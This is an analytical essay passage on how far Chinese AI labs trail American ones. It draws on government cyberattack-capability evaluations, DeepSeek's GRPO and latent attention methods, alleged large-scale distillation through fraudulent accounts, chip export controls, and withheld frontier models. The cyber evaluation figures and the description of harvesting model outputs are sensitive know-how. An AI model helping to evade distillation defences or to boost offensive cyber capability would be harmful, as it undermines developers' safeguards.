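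The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 matched one released five months before it. In longer exercises on simulated computer networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treated the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

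Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the testers did not name (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated network exercise with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the whole exercise in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

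Score gaps widen when the leaders speed up, so a score less than half the American average does not necessarily mean a lag of far more than a few months. UK AISI described the progress of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest jumps it had seen. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, so Kimi K3 had probably not caught up with the American models of three months earlier. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two assessments.

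For the joint test, the testers turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would refuse some of the same tasks. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity ability only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

In October, Epoch AI put the lag of GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, at six to seven months on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is longer than the four months UK AISI had measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, though the two groups used different tests, and close to Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models across all kinds of tasks. Measured in months, then, Chinese models are no further behind in cybersecurity than in other areas, even though the gap in scores is among the widest.

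Cybersecurity scores are also becoming a less reliable measure of what Chinese labs can do. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. A low score for that model could therefore reflect Moonshot's decision rather than its technical ability.

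## Whether Chinese labs have led with new ideas, and what sets the size of the gap

Hassabis also doubted that Chinese labs could invent something like the transformer. Whether he was right depends on what counts as leading, which could mean making an invention as important as the transformer, being the first to reach a new level of capability, or publishing methods that other labs adopt.

Older language models processed text one word after another. A transformer uses an operation called attention to relate each word directly to other words in the passage, so a computer can process the whole passage at once during training. Companies could then train much larger models by adding chips. Chinese labs still build on this design, so Hassabis was right on the narrow point, but no American lab has replaced it since 2017 either. Training models to reason at length before they answer may be the closest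 thing to a second invention of that size. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed four months later with R1 and, unlike OpenAI, published its method.

His explanation, "mindset", is harder to defend. In 2015 four researchers at the Beijing laboratory of an American company, Microsoft, invented residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and make it possible to train very deep networks. The original transformer depends on them.

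Every model to top Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have led only on narrower measures. GLM-5.2, for example, topped LiveBench's agentic coding ranking but did much worse on CAISI's private coding test. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes ByteDance's Seedance as among the most capable video generators and suggests that different Chinese companies may each beat the Americans at something without any of them leading overall. That would weaken Hassabis's case, but a model can be among the best at video without having been the first to reach a new level of capability.

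### Two DeepSeek methods that other labs adopted

Chinese labs do much better on published methods. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. The training program needs to know whether an answer was better than the model's usual attempt at that question. The standard method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to predict this, often one as large as the model itself. GRPO does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets the score

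(its reward − the group's mean) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If a model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer scores 0.75 ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.25 ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have scored only +0.58, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question, and its small mathematics model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on a benchmark of competition problems.

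DeepSeek's other widely copied method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when a model is running. In each layer, a transformer stores numbers for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In long conversations this store can take up much of a chip's memory. Latent attention keeps a compressed version from which the model can recover what it needs. In *DeepSeek-V2* (2024), DeepSeek reported that the store was 93.3% smaller than in its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, and that the new model could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast.

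Latent attention accounts for only part of that saving. The new model also had 60 layers instead of the old one's 95, and DeepSeek stored each number in about six bits instead of 16. Within a single layer, latent attention keeps 576 numbers per token, 72% fewer than the older model's 2,048.

Both methods have spread beyond China. The French company Mistral trained its reasoning model Magistral with a modified version of GRPO in 2025, and its Mistral Large 3 uses latent attention. Nvidia used GRPO for the largest of its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use either method, because they publish little about how they train their best models. The essay *America First* goes further, saying that several techniques pioneered in China have become central to model architecture in American labs.

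Prominent American developers are also building products on the Chinese open models themselves, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). In a timeline of important open-weight releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), nine of the ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese. This shows that Chinese models are useful, but a company can build on a model without learning anything new about how to make one.

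GRPO and latent attention are real inventions, though both refine earlier American ones. Both also save computing power, possibly because Chinese labs are short of chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the American chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways of doing more with fewer chips. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, but it fits the idea that scarcity influences what Chinese labs invent more than mindset does.

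Two advances from 2026 fit the same pattern. According to Gul, the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June, entirely on Chinese chips. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this, the design would be strong evidence against Hassabis's doubts about Chinese innovation, though it would still not be an advance comparable to the transformer.

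### How much distillation explains

Hassabis's account of the Chinese labs as fast followers doesn't explain how they follow so closely. American officials emphasise distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. In June it made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba.

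The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, compiled the figures in October in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The report lists at least 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek, through roughly 49,000 accounts in all. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

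DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in exchanges with the referees of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages that could include AI-generated text. According to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in July 2026, and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

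The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab gained. Reuters describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and produced 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be valuable. But Anthropic attributed by far the fewest exchanges to DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by April. That would be surprising if copying Claude were the main source of Chinese progress, although DeepSeek could have used other American models or accounts that Anthropic missed.

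An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, as SCSP acknowledges, because tests don't show where a capability came from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, which is close to Hassabis's worry.

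### Chips, money and Lin Junyang's odds

Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave a different explanation shortly before Hassabis's CNBC interview. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, citing a lack of computing power. Egypt Independent quotes him as saying that American companies were putting "massive compute into next-gen research, whereas we are relatively stretched thin". His estimate is about overtaking the leaders, so it is compatible with Chinese models being only months behind.

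People at Tencent and Zhipu were similarly pessimistic. One analyst suspected that they wanted to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). That is a reason to discount the precise odds, but the chip shortage is well documented. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese chipmakers can't make up the shortfall because the controls also limit how many chips they can produce. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Export controls don't explain all of that difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also points to Chinese labs' limited capital.

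The short lag is surprising given how much less computing power Chinese labs have. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. More chips don't speed up research in proportion, so Parrack estimates that the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. By a rough calculation, a Chinese lab working alone would make about 6.3 months of American progress in a year (12 ÷ 1.9) and so fall almost six months further behind every year.

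Yet Epoch AI's measurements show no such steady growth in the lag since 2023. The speed ratio may have been smaller in earlier years. The calculation also leaves out that Chinese labs can read published research, avoid approaches that failed elsewhere and train on the outputs of American models. Efficient methods such as latent attention help too. Limited compute may therefore be why Chinese labs haven't overtaken the leaders, while borrowing and efficiency have kept them from falling far behind.

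Compute has also been a better guide to the size of the gap than the momentum of Chinese releases. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but it did not do so on Epoch AI's index. The same commentary argued that the more important American advantage was in chips.

### Why the lag could grow to nine months

In late 2026 American companies and the US government restricted both of these supports. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts, according to Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026). Parekh also summarises reporting by The Information, a technology publication, that DeepSeek researchers in October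 put the gap at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if the companies blocked distillation completely.

By that estimate, Chinese labs would be another three to six months behind without distillation, so it still matters to their progress, but they would not be helpless without it. The figure was made public second-hand, and the researchers were guessing about the future. Still, they were talking among themselves and had less reason to exaggerate than an executive speaking in public. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives a figure of up to nine months, which may not be an independent estimate.

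DeepSeek's researchers made their estimate before the US government announced its chip rule on 16 November. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which the earlier controls allowed. Since 19 November, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries have needed a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, though existing sites have 90 days to get one. Moonshot relied on foreign data centres for most of its Nvidia computing power, including for training Kimi K3.

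The effects began to show within days. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Both reports come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). DeepSeek limited free users' conversations to save computing power, as Lim reported in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026).

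Longer intervals between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a company's models are always three months behind on release day and it releases one every six months, its lag rises from three months to nine before the next model appears, and averages six. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag rises to 15 months and averages nine. The national lag would grow less than this if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

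Over a longer period the restrictions could have the opposite effect. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect them to hurt at first but to give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip industry. That industry is still far behind Nvidia, whose chips, Parekh reports, provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power this year as those from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative.

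### Models that never leave the lab

All the benchmark and government estimates compare models that outsiders can use, so they leave out models that might never be released. In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, according to Raw Story's summary, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026).

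Permanently withholding models, unlike delaying their release, can make the measured lag more misleading every month. If Anthropic and OpenAI released nothing stronger than their current models, Chinese labs might match those within half a year. Public benchmarks would then show no lag, even if the private American models had advanced another half-year. Meanwhile, the American labs could use the private models for their own research, and Chinese labs could not distill from them.

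"Far stronger" can't be converted into months, however, and it may overstate how much more insiders know than outsiders. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), recorded two months earlier, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI doubted that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything non-public that justified much greater alarm. Denain thought they might see early signs of faster progress, such as more efficient training, before these appeared in a finished model. Safety problems can also reduce the private lead. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

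### What would happen if American labs slowed down

Some researchers and AI executives want American labs to "pace the frontier", or develop new models more slowly than they could, so that safety work can keep up. One objection is that a lead of a few months would soon disappear. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, reply that today's lag doesn't show how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into the part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and the part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes.

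If Chinese labs were six months behind and American labs stopped improving their models for a year, the outcome would depend on how fast Chinese labs can advance on their own. If they could only copy, they would reach the American level and stop there. At half the usual American pace, they would draw level at the end of the year. At the full pace, they would draw level after six months and finish the year six months ahead. The starting lag is the same in all three cases, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't show which outcome to expect.

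Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to distill from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Parrack is optimistic for a different reason. If 3.5 times the computing power makes an American lab's research 1.9 times as fast, the lab could match its Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security. But Parrack warns that an American lead won't protect against China if it can steal the models themselves.

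tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and American companies can do something about it. The restrictions that began in September could show how much Chinese labs can do without it. But the new chip rule arrived only two months later, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from losing American answers and how much from losing American chips.
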